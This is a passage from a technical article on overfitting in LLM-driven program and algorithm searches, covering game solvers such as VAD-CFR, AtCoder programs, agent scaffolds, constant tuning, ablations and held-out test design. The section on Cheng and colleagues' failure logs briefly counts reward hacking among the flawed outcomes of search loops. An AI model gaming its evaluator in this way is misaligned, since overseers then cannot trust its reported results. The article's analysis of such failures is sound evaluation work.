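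The same tuning hardly affected EoH's rule, which has only four constants. On its own distribution with 1,000 items, its excess went from 2.18% to 2.17%. For the code-only version, no combination of its two constants within a small range did better than the original. These results suggest that the number of thresholds mattered as well as the number of instances, though the rules also differ in other ways.

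### Programs for AtCoder contests

AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, runs competitions for problems that have no practical exact solution, so programs earn points for the quality of their answers. The private tests that decide the final ranking come from the same instance generator as the public ones, which makes them a good check for selection loss. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs that had improved on the public tests during the searches in their dataset and rescored them on the private tests.

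The paper reports results for 30 combinations of a search framework and a problem. In nine of these, the program also improved on the private tests. In another nine, it got worse there despite its public gain, and in the remaining 12, the private score didn't change. According to the paper's text, two of the four frameworks overfit on at least 30% of their problems, but its counts give three: EvoX (three of eight), OpenEvolve (three of nine) and ShinkaEvolve (two of six). GEPA, the fourth, overfit on one of seven.

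These percentages don't reflect the size of each loss. EvoX's three losses were 1, 3 and 45 rating points, which may be too small to matter. Only three of the nine losses exceeded 200 points, but OpenEvolve lost 1,995 on one problem and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 on another, where OpenEvolve gained 1,606.

Slightly mistuned constants are unlikely to lower a rating by 2,000 points. A program that crashes or runs out of time on some of the private tests could lose that much, though Pelleriti and colleagues do not give the causes. If that happened, a few more public tests might have revealed the fault. Detecting small losses from fitted constants would take many more tests.

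Overfitting seems more common on some problems than on others. On one problem, three of the four frameworks lost between 45 and 489 points, while ShinkaEvolve gained 30. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the problem predicts overfitting better than the framework does, but they have very little data to support this because most problems had at most one clear loss.

### Agent scaffolds and lucky scores

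In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) found a larger and more consistent loss in agent scaffolds, which are programs that call a language model several times to solve a task, for example by asking for an answer and then for a critique. They compared scaffolds from two search loops, ShinkaEvolve and an older system called ADAS, with the best of 50 scaffolds that a language model wrote independently of one another. They also tested a simple human-designed alternative, which was to ask the model each question five or ten times and take the most common answer.

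The searches chose scaffolds by their accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition, with three attempts at each of 30 questions. On the 2025 questions, every chosen scaffold lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy and did worse than majority voting, which lost only about 5. Majority voting had not been selected from many candidates, so its drop roughly measures how much harder the 2025 questions were. By that measure, at least about 5 points of each scaffold's drop had some other cause.

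Selection alone could explain a loss of this size. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a scaffold's accuracy to half a point would take more than 60 attempts at each question. The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, so with three attempts it is about 2.2 points. The best score among 50 equally good scaffolds would then be about 5 points too high on average. This is only a rough match, because real scaffolds differ in quality and Gideoni and colleagues' estimate comes from majority voting on the 2025 questions.

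Gideoni and colleagues also ran the chosen scaffolds ten times on the same 2024 questions, and the scaffolds scored lower than they had during the searches. Harder questions can't explain this part of the drop, because the questions were identical. A search can therefore overfit to random variation in a test without fitting any property of its questions.

With ten attempts per question, any advantage of ShinkaEvolve's more elaborate search over writing scaffolds independently was too small to detect. A run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had an estimated 49% probability of beating a run of an independently written one.

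Testing one scaffold typically costs $1 to $10, so repeating every evaluation dozens of times would be expensive. Gideoni and colleagues instead tested all the independently written scaffolds cheaply and repeated the evaluation only for those that might be the best. This procedure picked a better scaffold, whose performance carried over to the 2025 questions, where it did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

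## How much of a gain is tuning

An evolved algorithm can keep its lead on unseen instances even if most of that lead comes from well-chosen constants. An older algorithm might catch up once someone adjusts its constants on the same instances and at the same horizon. To separate the two effects, write a program as a structure $s$ with constants $\theta$, and let $f(s,\theta)$ be its score. The lead of a new program over an old one is then

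$$f(s_1,\theta_1)-f(s_0,\theta_0) = \big[f(s_0,\theta_0^*)-f(s_0,\theta_0)\big] + \big[f(s_1,\theta_1)-f(s_0,\theta_0^*)\big]$$

where $\theta_0^*$ stands for the best constants for the old structure. The first bracket is what the old program would have gained from tuning, and the second is what remains for the new program. Researchers can estimate these parts by retuning programs, and they can find out which parts of a program matter by removing them one at a time, which is called ablation.

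### Nine types of edit

Pelleriti and colleagues published their 121 runs as a dataset called EvoTrace. The runs lasted 100 iterations each and covered 16 tasks, six from mathematics and ten from AtCoder, using five language models. The dataset includes the code, score and prompt for more than 10,000 programs. With a companion package, EvoReplay, researchers can rerun a stored program with new constants or a different model.

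A language model sorted every edit into one or more of nine types. Hyperparameter tuning changes only numbers, while local refinement adjusts an existing routine. An architectural change replaces a core part of the algorithm, composition adds a part, and pruning removes one. Efficiency edits make the code faster without changing what it computes. The other types are bug fixes, reorganized code, and added or removed libraries. The model's labels exactly matched a human's on 74.5% of a sample of 200 edits.

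Tuning was the most frequent type of edit, but structural edits were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were 1.55 times as high for architectural changes as for other edits, and 1.61 times as high for efficiency edits. Library changes had the highest odds ratio, 3.58, but this is based on only 104 edits, and library changes were the only type for which the model's labels failed the check against the human's.

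Tuning still contributed to many of the gains. It was 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new best score as among all edits. Two thirds of the edits had more than one label. One edit, for example, deleted the last phase of a simulated annealing program and changed its temperature, cooling rate, run length and number of restarts. The score rose by 0.067, but it's impossible to tell from the labels which change was responsible.

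Some of the tuning undid and repeated earlier changes. In one run, the model changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored the old value four iterations later, and then deleted and restored it again. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage.

The edit format may encourage models to retune constants. On one AtCoder problem, old lines with new numbers made up 20% of the changed lines when a model returned edits, but 2% when it rewrote whole programs. Rewrites change more lines in total, which lowers the percentage, so the difference in the number of retuned constants may be smaller. The search that produced VAD-CFR used find-and-replace edits that could match at most four lines at a time, a convenient format for changing a number.

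### The tuning ceiling

The tuning ceiling of a program is the best score it can reach if only its constants change:

$$f^*(s) = \max_{\theta} f(s,\theta)$$

If tuning alone can bring a program from the middle of a run up to the run's final best score, the later structural changes weren't necessary to reach that score.

Pelleriti and colleagues estimated this ceiling for 36 mid-run programs from the mathematical tasks. A language model picked up to eight constants in each program and proposed a range for each one, often several orders of magnitude wide. Bayesian optimization then tried 24 settings. The first eight were random, and it chose the other 16 with a statistical model of how the score depends on the constants. The evaluator from the original search scored every setting.

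Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. Pelleriti and colleagues compare 15 of them with the final best score of their run, and 13 matched or beat that score after tuning. The largest gain was on the problem of placing points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. The full run of 100 iterations reached a score of 0.521, while a tuned program from the middle of the same run reached 0.886.

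These estimates of the tuning ceiling are probably too low, because they used only 24 trials per program. For six programs, none of the 24 settings did as well as the program's existing constants, even though the true ceiling can't be below the existing score. However, a mid-run program already includes the structural changes from earlier in the run, so the result shows only that tuning could often have replaced the later part of a search. Pelleriti and colleagues have not yet tried this on the AtCoder tasks, and nobody has reported a tuning ceiling for the game solvers.

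Some search loops now tune candidates before comparing them. *MadEvolve* (2026), which evolves algorithms for cosmology, does this in an inner loop with a limited budget, because a good idea with badly chosen constants could otherwise lose to a worse idea. It also aims for as few free constants as possible, on the grounds that such algorithms usually generalize better. In *TIDE* (2026), which also tunes constants separately from the code, tuned programs often beat the untuned ones that the language model proposed afterwards.

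Tuning every candidate in an inner loop makes the comparison between structures fairer, but it can increase overfitting because the inner loop uses the same evaluator. If the game-solving search had tuned every candidate's warm start at 1,000 iterations, the winning threshold would probably have suited that horizon even better.

### Tuning the baselines as well

The toy model of averaging shows how misleading an untuned baseline can be. At 1,000 iterations, a threshold of 500 cuts the error of a plain average by 55%. Weights of $t^2$ do almost as well without a threshold, and for weights of $t^p$ in general,

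$$T \times \text{mean squared error} = \left(\frac{p+1}{p+0.5}\right)^2 + 0.284\,\frac{(p+1)^2}{2p+1}$$

Setting $p = 0$ gives a plain average. The minimum is 1.94, at $p \approx 2.4$, which is the same as with the threshold of 500. So the threshold has no lead once the older method also has one tuned constant.

The same thing has happened with optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a neural network's weights during training. Several papers had claimed that newer optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned all the optimizers carefully and compared them at the end of training. Many of the speedups were smaller than claimed. The fastest optimizers were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2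 billion. Wen, Hall and Ma also warn against copying settings from one optimizer to another, because the best values differ.

VAD-CFR has a tuning advantage over some of its rivals. The search selected VAD-CFR's constants on four games at 1,000 iterations, while the recommended exponents of Discounted CFR come from its inventors' experiments in 2019. Li and colleagues don't mention retuning any baseline. The comparison with HS-PCFR+(30) is fairer, because Zhang and colleagues used three small games to derive its schedule for 1,000-iteration runs.

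A more informative test would add a warm start to Discounted CFR as a fourth constant and tune all four on the scoring games at 1,000 iterations. VAD-CFR becomes about a hundred times as exploitable without its warm start, so an older algorithm might improve a lot with one. If the tuned version came close to VAD-CFR, VAD-CFR's other mechanisms would account for little of its advantage. Both algorithms have to be tuned for the same number of iterations, since constants chosen for 10,000 could put a baseline at a disadvantage at 1,000.

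A small measured lead can remain after equal tuning, though. In *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models*, Pirazzini and Lange (2026) used ShinkaEvolve to write fast solvers for least squares, the problem of fitting a linear relationship to data with the smallest squared error. On one task, they ran the search ten times and a standard tuner ten times, all from the same starting program. The evolved solvers averaged 1.55 seconds and the tuned ones 1.62. That 5% difference is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could be chance.

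However, the tuner needed a lot of expert help to get that close. Pirazzini and Lange gave it a long list of options, including different ways of compressing the data and different iterative solvers, so it could change much of the program's structure as well as its numbers. When they restricted it to the options from an earlier study, it found nothing faster than their best human-designed baseline. Even with the long list, the evolved solvers were about 40% faster than those produced by another standard tuner. A tuning ceiling therefore depends on which choices count as constants and on how well the tuner searches them.

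Pirazzini and Lange also broke down the speedup of one evolved solver. A looser stopping rule made it 1.12 times as fast, and most of the rest came from compressing the data by sampling rows. Another 50 trials of ordinary tuning on three constants sped the solver up by a further factor of 1.11, so the search had found a good structure but not the best constants for its own evaluator.

Prompts and problem formulations can also make a comparison unfair. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on the circle-packing problem with its default prompt, which contains expert hints, and with a prompt that had almost none. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with the default prompt, but in only one of three with the other. On another problem, AlphaEvolve and the methods they tested had all lowered a mathematical bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues reformulated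 the problem, ShinkaEvolve and two much simpler methods all reached 0.3482, an improvement nearly 20 times as large.

### Removing parts of VAD-CFR

Li and colleagues removed five parts of VAD-CFR one at a time. For each game $g$, they compared the exploitability of the full algorithm with that of the simplified one:

$$s_g = \log_{10}\text{Expl}_{\text{full}}(g) - \log_{10}\text{Expl}_{\text{simplified}}(g)$$

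A positive score means that the simplified algorithm is better. A score of −2 means that its exploitability is $10^2$, or 100, times as high. To combine the games, they took the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Converted into factors, the results are:

| Version | Exploitability on the four scoring games, relative to VAD-CFR | Exploitability on the 14 test games, relative to VAD-CFR |
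|---|---|---|
| No volatility tracking | 7.0 times | 1.07 times |
| No boost to positive regrets | 9.0 times | 1.6 times |
| No optimism or strategy exponent | 11 million times | 8.0 times |
| Equal discounting of positive and negative regrets | 16,000 times | 12 times |
| No warm start | 180,000 times | 101 times |
| WOP-CFR | 6.3 times | 0.76 times |

Li and colleagues used these results to build a simplified algorithm, WOP-CFR (warm-started optimistic predictive CFR), which keeps only the warm start, the unequal discounting, and the optimism with its strategy exponent. It is about six times as exploitable as VAD-CFR on the scoring games but 24% less exploitable on the test games. This is good evidence that some of the discarded mechanisms suited the four scoring games in particular.

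The factors for the scoring games should be read with some caution. The interquartile mean of four games averages only two of them, possibly a different two in each row. Factors also easily become very large when the full algorithm's exploitability is close to zero. The search picked its winner by plain average exploitability, which such tiny values barely affect, so a factor of 11 million doesn't mean that optimism made VAD-CFR win.

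A 60% increase in exploitability is fairly large, although Li and colleagues describe the boost's effect on the test games as marginal. Surprisingly, removing either the boost or the volatility tracking alone makes the algorithm worse, while WOP-CFR, which has neither, is better. Li and colleagues attribute this to tight coupling between the parts, but the harm could also have come from the factors that weight each iteration by the size of its regrets. WOP-CFR drops these too, and none of the five ablations is described as testing them.

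To test unequal discounting, the ablation changes VAD-CFR's exponent for negative regret totals from −0.1 to 1.5. At iteration 1,000, an exponent of −0.1 keeps 33% of an old negative total, while 1.5 keeps more than 99.99%. Discounted CFR's recommended exponent of 0 would keep 50%. The ablation shows that forgetting negative regrets quickly is useful, but not that −0.1 is better than the standard 0.

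### Simplifying SHOR-PSRO

SHOR-PSRO depends heavily on one part, a loop of optimistic regret matching. Without it, exploitability was 196 times as high on the scoring games and 19 times as high on the test games. Most of the other parts mattered much less. Removing the schedule that ends at iteration 75 raised exploitability by 27% on the scoring games but lowered it by 4% on the test games. Removing the pull toward the best single strategy raised it by 17% and lowered it by 5%, respectively.

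Li and colleagues call these increases of 27% and 17% negligible and say that the decreases on the test games confirm overfitting. Both statements are hard to accept together, because the decreases are much smaller than the increases. The results justify removing the schedule, since a simpler program that does about as well on new games is preferable. But a 4% difference over 14 games is weak evidence that the schedule was harmful.

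In one ablation, the rule for growing the collections also produced the final answer, replacing a separate rule. This lowered exploitability by 40% on the scoring games and by 5% on the test games. The separate rule was therefore unnecessary complexity, and by this measure it didn't fit even the scoring games well.

The simplified version, PM-PSRO (projection matching PSRO), subtracts the average payoff from each strategy's payoff and applies regret matching to the result. It uses the same rule for both purposes and has two numeric settings, which set the number of inner steps, compared with 18 settings in SHOR-PSRO. PM-PSRO is 9% more exploitable than SHOR-PSRO on the scoring games and 13% less on the test games. It has no schedule tied to a run of 100 iterations, and multiplying the stakes by ten doesn't change its strategies.

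PM-PSRO and SHOR-PSRO also did well in runs of other lengths. Li and colleagues tested them on random games with three to five players and 20 to 100 actions per player, using two payoff distributions and 1,000 games for each combination of players, actions and distribution. Each run had as many iterations as each player had actions, so runs lasted 20 to 100 iterations. Both algorithms beat every baseline in every combination. This is evidence that their advantage doesn't depend on running for exactly 100 iterations, though no run was longer than that.

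### A threshold of 500 or none at all

VAD-CFR and WOP-CFR had no such test. The ablation of the warm start compares a threshold of 500 only with a threshold of zero, always at 1,000 iterations. Exploitability rises a hundredfold with the threshold at zero, so skipping early iterations helps a great deal in runs of that length, but the ablation doesn't show that 500 is a good number to skip.

When the toy model is run for 1,000 iterations, removing the threshold roughly doubles the error, whether the threshold was 300, 500 or 700. An ablation would therefore identify any of these values as essential. It would give the same result for a threshold of $T/2$, which is also 500 when $T = 1{,}000$.

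Li and colleagues also left the other constants unchanged when they removed the warm start. Retuning them could recover part of the loss. For example, raising the exponent in WOP-CFR's weights from 2 to 10 would reduce the first half's share of the total weight from 12.5% to about 0.05%, whatever the length of the run. HS-PCFR+(30) suppresses its early iterations in much the same way. The factor of 100 therefore measures the loss from deleting the threshold alone, and a retuned algorithm without a threshold might lose much less.

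WOP-CFR keeps seven of VAD-CFR's sixteen constants, including the 500 and the 100. Simplifying the algorithm removed its dependence on the payoff scale but not on the number of iterations.

WOP-CFR's advantage over VAD-CFR is also less clear than the 24% suggests. When each is compared with the human-designed baselines, WOP-CFR has the lowest exploitability on 14 of the 18 games and VAD-CFR on 15. By interquartile mean over all 18 games, WOP-CFR's exploitability is 18% higher than VAD-CFR's. The 24% may also be slightly too optimistic because the test games helped determine which parts to keep. A cleaner estimate would require games that nobody had used when designing WOP-CFR.

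Eleven of the 14 test games are also closely related to the scoring games, as variants of poker, Goofspiel or Liar's Dice. The other three, one Colonel Blotto game and two Battleship games, come from different families. The interquartile mean discards the most extreme scores, so it could leave out all three. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their main result mostly reflects generalization within the same families.

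They also note that both algorithms come from a single AlphaEvolve run. Pelleriti and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how much another run might differ. For each of 36 moments when a search had found a new best program, they gave the language model the same prompt ten more times. It almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs reached a median of 76% of the original score. Pirazzini and Lange's ten independent runs also produced solvers that differed in detail but were similarly fast. A second search for game solvers might likewise find an algorithm about as good as VAD-CFR but built from different parts, and ablating it could lead to a different simplified version.

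## Tests that detect fitting to the setup

A check can expose a fitted constant only if it varies the property the search fitted it to, so no single check is enough. For example, removing the warm start from VAD-CFR shows that the algorithm needs one in runs of 1,000 iterations, but testing whether a 500-iteration warm start suits only that run length requires changing the run length.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses | Reported for VAD-CFR |
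|---|---|---|---|
| Other horizons | Constants that suit one run length | Constants that suit only the scoring games | No |
| Unseen games | Constants and mechanisms that suit only the scoring games | Constants tied to a run length that all the games share | Yes, on 14 games |
| Small changes to each constant | Values that are best only in the scoring setup | Values that have a wide range of good alternatives at the scored horizon but fail elsewhere | No |
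| Rescaled payoffs | Constants with a hidden unit | Constants measured in iterations, and pure numbers | No |
| Deliberate search for bad instances | Failures that nobody thought to test for | How often such instances occur in practice | No |

### Five thresholds at five horizons

The most direct test of VAD-CFR's 500-iteration averaging threshold would be to run the algorithm with thresholds of 0, 250, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 at horizons of 600, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 iterations. It would also include a variant that starts averaging at $T/2$, where $T$ is the horizon.

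This takes less computing than it seems to, because the average never influences how VAD-CFR plays. The sequence of strategies is the same for every threshold. Let $S_t$ be the weighted total of the strategies at a decision point after $t$ iterations, without any warm start. With a threshold of $w$ and a horizon of $T$, the output is proportional to

$$S_T - S_w$$

One run of 10,000 iterations per game, with about ten saved copies of the total, therefore covers every combination. Running all 18 games this way takes ten times as many iterations as the original evaluation of VAD-CFR.

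The best threshold at each horizon, $w^*(T)$, would help to separate two explanations. If early strategies are bad for a fixed number of iterations, it should stay near 500. If averaging works best over a fixed share of the run, it should grow with $T$. Both possibilities fit the formula

$$w^*(T) = 500\left(\frac{T}{1{,}000}\right)^b$$

with $b = 0$ for a fixed count and $b = 1$ for a fixed share. The two explanations agree at 1,000 iterations, but at 10,000 the first predicts a best threshold of 500 and the second predicts 5,000. An intermediate result is also possible. With $b = 0.5$, the best threshold at 10,000 would be about 1,580, so it would be worth saving extra copies of the total to test more thresholds.

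If the best threshold stays the same as $T$ changes, that would support the idea that 500 reflects something about the games. But the early phase may be longer in some games than in others, so the results should be reported game by game. If the best threshold were 200 in one game and 900 in another, 500 would be a compromise that suited the four scoring games. If the best threshold grows with $T$, skipping early strategies is still a good idea, but 500 is fitted to the horizon. If the best threshold is always close to the end of the run, the warm start is probably making up for weights that don't favor late iterations strongly enough.

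In long runs, the choice of threshold may hardly matter, because the first 500 iterations carry so little weight. The experiment should therefore also measure how much a user loses by keeping 500:

$$\text{loss}(T) = \frac{\text{Expl}_{500}(T)}{\min_w \text{Expl}_w(T)}$$

A loss of 1 means that no tested threshold does better than the fixed one. If the loss were 1 at 1,000 iterations and 3 at 10,000, exploitability after the longer run would be three times as high with the fixed threshold as with the best one tested.

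VAD-CFR could have a loss of 3 and still beat every older algorithm, so the baselines need to run at the same horizons. Discounted CFR needs only one long run, but HS-PCFR+(30) takes the total number of iterations as an input, so it needs a separate run for each horizon, for a total of 18,600 iterations per game. VAD-CFR's optimism constant of 100 also needs a new run for every value tested, because the constant affects play.

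Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Li and colleagues plot exploitability throughout each run, which covers horizons between 500 and 1,000 because VAD-CFR's first 600 iterations, for example, are the same however long the run lasts. But those curves all use a threshold of 500, so they can't show which threshold is best.

### What the 18 games can reveal

The test games vary widely in size. Five-card Goofspiel has 347,810 information states, 57 times as many as the largest scoring game, so testing on it would probably have revealed a constant that worked only in small games.

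The number of choices varies much less. In 15 of the 18 games, players have an average of 2.0 to 2.4 actions per decision. The exceptions are Colonel Blotto, with 66, and the two Battleship games, with 4 and 6, which are also the only games from families that the search never used. If VAD-CFR did badly on them, it would be hard to tell whether the new family or the larger number of actions was responsible.

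Three games are also too few to show that an algorithm transfers to new families. Even if VAD-CFR had beaten every baseline on all three, an algorithm that wins on only 37% of new games would do the same about one time in twenty. The two Battleship games differ only in board size, so the three games provide even less evidence than three independent ones would.

Li and colleagues chose the suite to vary the number of players, game tree size, the kind of strategy required, move order and the information available to players, but not run length.

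A stricter test of transfer would repeat the search without Goofspiel and then test the result on all six Goofspiel games. However, each repeat would produce a different algorithm, so this would test the search method more than VAD-CFR itself.

### Random games for the second search

In the tests of SHOR-PSRO and PM-PSRO on random games, the run length varies from 20 to 100 iterations and equals the number of actions each player has.

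Both algorithms extended their lead over the baselines during these runs, and most baselines stopped improving before the halfway point. A 20-iteration run covers 27% of SHOR-PSRO's schedule, which ends at iteration 75. SHOR-PSRO still beat the baselines, so its advantage in short runs doesn't depend on reaching the final settings.

But no run went beyond the scored horizon of 100. The test also changes run length and game size together, so it can't separate their effects. And it can't simply continue for longer, because a player with 100 actions has nothing new to add once all 100 are in the collection.

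A longer test would need larger random games. A three-player game with 300 actions per player has 27 million action combinations, which fit in an ordinary computer's memory. It would be easier to run the existing poker and dice games for 300 iterations, since players in most of them have far more than 300 strategies. That would also test the limits on SHOR-PSRO's inner loops.

### Small changes to each constant

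Another check is to raise and lower each constant by, say, 10% and run each changed version on both the scoring games and the held-out games. If the search tuned a constant well, a change in either direction should worsen results on the scoring games. If both changes also worsen results on the held-out games, the value suits both sets. But if one of them improves results on the held-out games, the best value for those games is different, which is a sign that the search fitted the constant to the scoring games.

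VAD-CFR has sixteen constants, so changing each in two ways would give 32 altered versions. Six of the constants affect only the average, so one run that keeps several averages can cover all their versions. The other ten need two runs each, which brings the total to 21 runs per game.

This check can easily miss a constant fitted to the horizon. At 1,000 iterations, thresholds of 450 and 550 may do almost as well as 500, even if the best threshold at 10,000 iterations is 5,000. The check therefore needs repeating at other horizons. Constants can also compensate for one another, and changing one at a time then makes each value look more important than it is.

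Large changes are also useful because they identify constants that have no effect. For example, raising the unused limit on VAD-CFR's averaging exponent from 4 to 40 would leave every score unchanged, so someone could delete the limit.

### Changing the units

One can test whether an algorithm depends on the units of the payoffs by running each game a second time with every payoff multiplied by 4, then dividing the resulting exploitability by 4. The result should match the exploitability from the first run. A factor of 4 is convenient because binary arithmetic multiplies by 4 without rounding. The game solvers are deterministic, so any difference beyond rounding error is a failure, and no statistics are needed.

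VAD-CFR would fail the test wherever its assumed maximum regret of 2.0 affects the result. WOP-CFR and PM-PSRO should pass. A failure alone doesn't show that the results get worse, and checking that would also require comparing the algorithm with Discounted CFR at several scales.

The 18-game suite can't replace this test, even though its stakes vary. A player can lose 13 chips in Leduc poker and only one point in Liar's Dice, but these games differ in so many other ways that a poor result in one would be weak evidence about the effect of stakes.

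The order in which the program visits decision points shouldn't affect the result either, but it may in VAD-CFR. The code stores its volatility estimate in the object that updates the regrets, not with the data for each decision point. That object receives the decision point as an argument, which suggests that one object serves the whole game. If so, the estimate covers about the last ten decision points visited instead of the last ten iterations at one decision point. Reordering the branches of the game tree would then change the result, and running a game with its actions listed in reverse order would show whether it does.

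### Looking for bad instances

Random test instances can miss the cases where an algorithm does worst. In *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs*, Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues (2025) used an analysis tool to search for such cases. They started with a method that Microsoft uses to route traffic through its network. The method sends small demands along their shortest paths and finds the best routes for the rest. The tool looked for traffic patterns on which this method falls furthest short of optimal routing.

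In one such pattern, a few large demands share bottlenecks with many small ones. The method commits the small demands first, which leaves too little room for the large ones. The language model wrote a specialized rule for this kind of traffic that routes the largest demands first.

Robusta, a system by Karimi and colleagues, gives a FunSearch-style search loop examples of instances where a method performs badly, along with suggestions based on why it failed. The resulting algorithms performed about 28 times better in the worst case than those from ordinary FunSearch, and better on average too. On a 196-node network, larger than the one used in the search, the worst gap to optimal routing was 27%, compared with 46% for the original method.

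The factor of 28 comes from a single routing problem. The comparison favors Robusta because ordinary FunSearch scored its candidates on random traffic, while Robusta used the kind of bad instances on which both were tested. Language models couldn't reliably write the mathematical model of an algorithm that the analysis tool needs, so Karimi and colleagues generated bad instances only for the original method and reused them throughout the search. The evolved algorithms may have new weaknesses that these instances don't reveal.

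A search for games on which VAD-CFR does badly wouldn't need such a model, because small games run quickly and exploitability can be computed exactly in them. A program could vary the payoffs, the number of actions and the horizon, and keep the games on which VAD-CFR loses to Discounted CFR by the widest margin. Every algorithm does badly on some instances, so the program should search equally hard for games where Discounted CFR loses. Sim and colleagues did this for packing rules when they collected item orders that favored each of nine rules.

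### Validation traces and shorter code

*Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify failures in 420 logs from search loops for computer systems. About a third were crashes or exhausted budgets, and about half were searches that stopped making progress. The remaining sixth or so were flawed algorithms, a category that includes overfitting, reward hacking, ignored constraints and trivial changes. That share probably understates how common overfitting is, because an overfitted program looks like a success until someone tests it on other data.

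One of Cheng and colleagues' tasks was to schedule computing jobs on "spot" machines, which are cheap but which the cloud provider can withdraw at any time. Some evolved policies collapsed on availability patterns that hadn't appeared during the search. To reduce this risk, Cheng and colleagues used only 30% of the recorded traces for feedback during the search. But they measured the final result on the full set, which apparently includes that 30%.

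The best policy improved average cost savings by 7% over the best published policy. If the improvement was 12% on the traces used for feedback, it was only 4.9% on the other 70%. Reporting the results for that 70% separately would show whether the improvement was smaller there.

In their follow-up paper, Cheng and colleagues recommend varied workloads, separate validation sets and a penalty on the number of lines of code. Their evidence on varied workloads is mixed. They write in the main text that using a single availability pattern made policies perform worse on unseen workloads. But in the appendix they cite for this claim, they compare policies developed on 3% of the training traces with policies developed on all of them, and describe the results as similar.

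They don't measure the effect of a code-length penalty. Such a penalty should discourage programs that list a special case for each trace, but it can't discourage a threshold of 500, which takes up no more lines than a threshold of 200. A penalty for each numeric constant would come closer to discouraging such thresholds, but the warm start would probably remain, because removing it makes VAD-CFR so much worse at the scored horizon.

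Limiting feedback may also reduce overfitting. On the spot-machine task, Cheng and colleagues varied how much feedback the language model received. Costs fell by 7.7% when it received only the total cost, 13.0% when it received the five worst scenarios, and 10.2% when it received a detailed breakdown for every trace. Cheng and colleagues attribute the weaker result with full detail to overfitting, which fits the theory that a search can overfit more when it receives more information. But the difference between 13.0% and 10.2% may be chance, because the final cost typically varied by 0.5% to 5% between repeated runs in their main experiments on this task.

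### Larger models and longer training

A search can also test its best candidates at a larger scale. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) used a search loop to improve DeltaNet, a human-designed language model architecture that processes long texts efficiently. The loop generated 1,350 designs and first tested them in models with 20 million parameters. It then tested the promising ones at 340 million parameters, where 105 beat DeltaNet.

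This second stage made the models larger but kept the amount of training text at one billion tokens (word fragments). It therefore couldn't reveal designs that worked only with short training. A third stage could, because it trained five of the designs at 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. It also added six benchmarks that the search hadn't used. The table gives each model's lead over DeltaNet in percentage points, together with that of Mamba2, a human design:

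| Model | Lead on benchmarks used in the search | Lead on held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| FusionGatedFIRNet | +1.52 | +0.25 |
| PathGateFusionNet | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| HierGateNet | +0.83 | +0.66 |
| ContentSharpRouter | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | −0.02 | +0.19 |
| Mamba2 | +0.71 | −0.13 |

The five evolved designs lead by an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks used in the search and 0.29 on the held-out ones. Mamba2, which this search didn't produce, shows a similar drop, so the evolved designs' drop may not come from overfitting. Better architectures may improve scores less on the held-out benchmarks. Differences of a few tenths of a point could also come from chance in training.

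Xu and colleagues advertise a 0.97-point lead for FusionGatedFIRNet, but that figure combines held-out benchmarks with the others. The 0.25-point lead on held-out benchmarks alone is a better guide to performance on new tasks.

They also evolved algorithms for training language models by reinforcement learning. Ten beat the standard algorithm, GRPO, on a model with 4 billion parameters after 150 training steps. The ten were then tried on a model with 14 billion parameters for 300 steps, with added tests in areas such as finance and coding. Three showed significant improvements in every area. The other seven may have been overfitted, but they also faced a stricter standard. Because the model, the run length and the tasks all changed at once, it's unclear which change mattered. Running the small model for 300 steps would have isolated the effect of run length.

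Xu and colleagues' search also used a language model to judge qualities such as complexity and originality. Such a judge might flag a suspicious constant, but its ratings were part of the score, so the search could overfit to them. An independent check would require a separate judge.

### How a held-out set wears out

As the theory of adaptive data analysis predicts, repeated use gradually turns a held-out set into another scoring set.

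Suppose a developer keeps revising VAD-CFR and accepts a revision if it wins on at least 10 of the 14 held-out games. A revision that is no better than the original, with an even chance of winning each game, passes 9% of the time. With ten such revisions, the chance that at least one passes is 61%, and with 32 it is 95%. These figures assume that the games and revisions are independent. Related revisions tend to pass or fail together, so the actual chance may grow more slowly as the developer tries more of them.

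Despite its name, a "validation set" can be used to guide the search. Cheng and colleagues write that OpenEvolve, one of the frameworks they used, runs each new program on the validation instances and archives the programs that score higher. GEPA, another of the frameworks, uses results on individual validation instances to choose the next parent. Over 100 rounds, such a set influences the search many times, so good results on it aren't evidence of generalization.

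The usual solution is to keep a third set and test on it only once, after all choices are final. Li and colleagues' 14 test games can no longer serve as that set for WOP-CFR, or for any successor to VAD-CFR whose designers have studied the published results.

New instances avoid the problem if they are easy to generate, as with random games or lists of items to pack. New run lengths are even easier to generate. Once an algorithm is frozen, a tester can draw 20 run lengths at random between 600 and 10,000 and report the results for all of them. The developers can't have fitted a constant to any of these lengths, because nobody knew them during the search.

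## When fitting to the setup is legitimate

Some programs would fail all of these tests without harm. Whether a fitted constant is a fault depends on what the search was meant to produce and what people claim about the result.

### Objects that anyone can check

Sometimes researchers want one mathematical object and will discard the program that finds it. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to fill grids with as many ones as possible without letting any three rows and three columns meet in nine ones. For a grid with 11 rows and 21 columns, the winning program starts from a hard-coded grid with 111 ones. It tries up to 300 random seeds, each time removing a few ones and refilling the grid, and stops when it reaches 116 ones.

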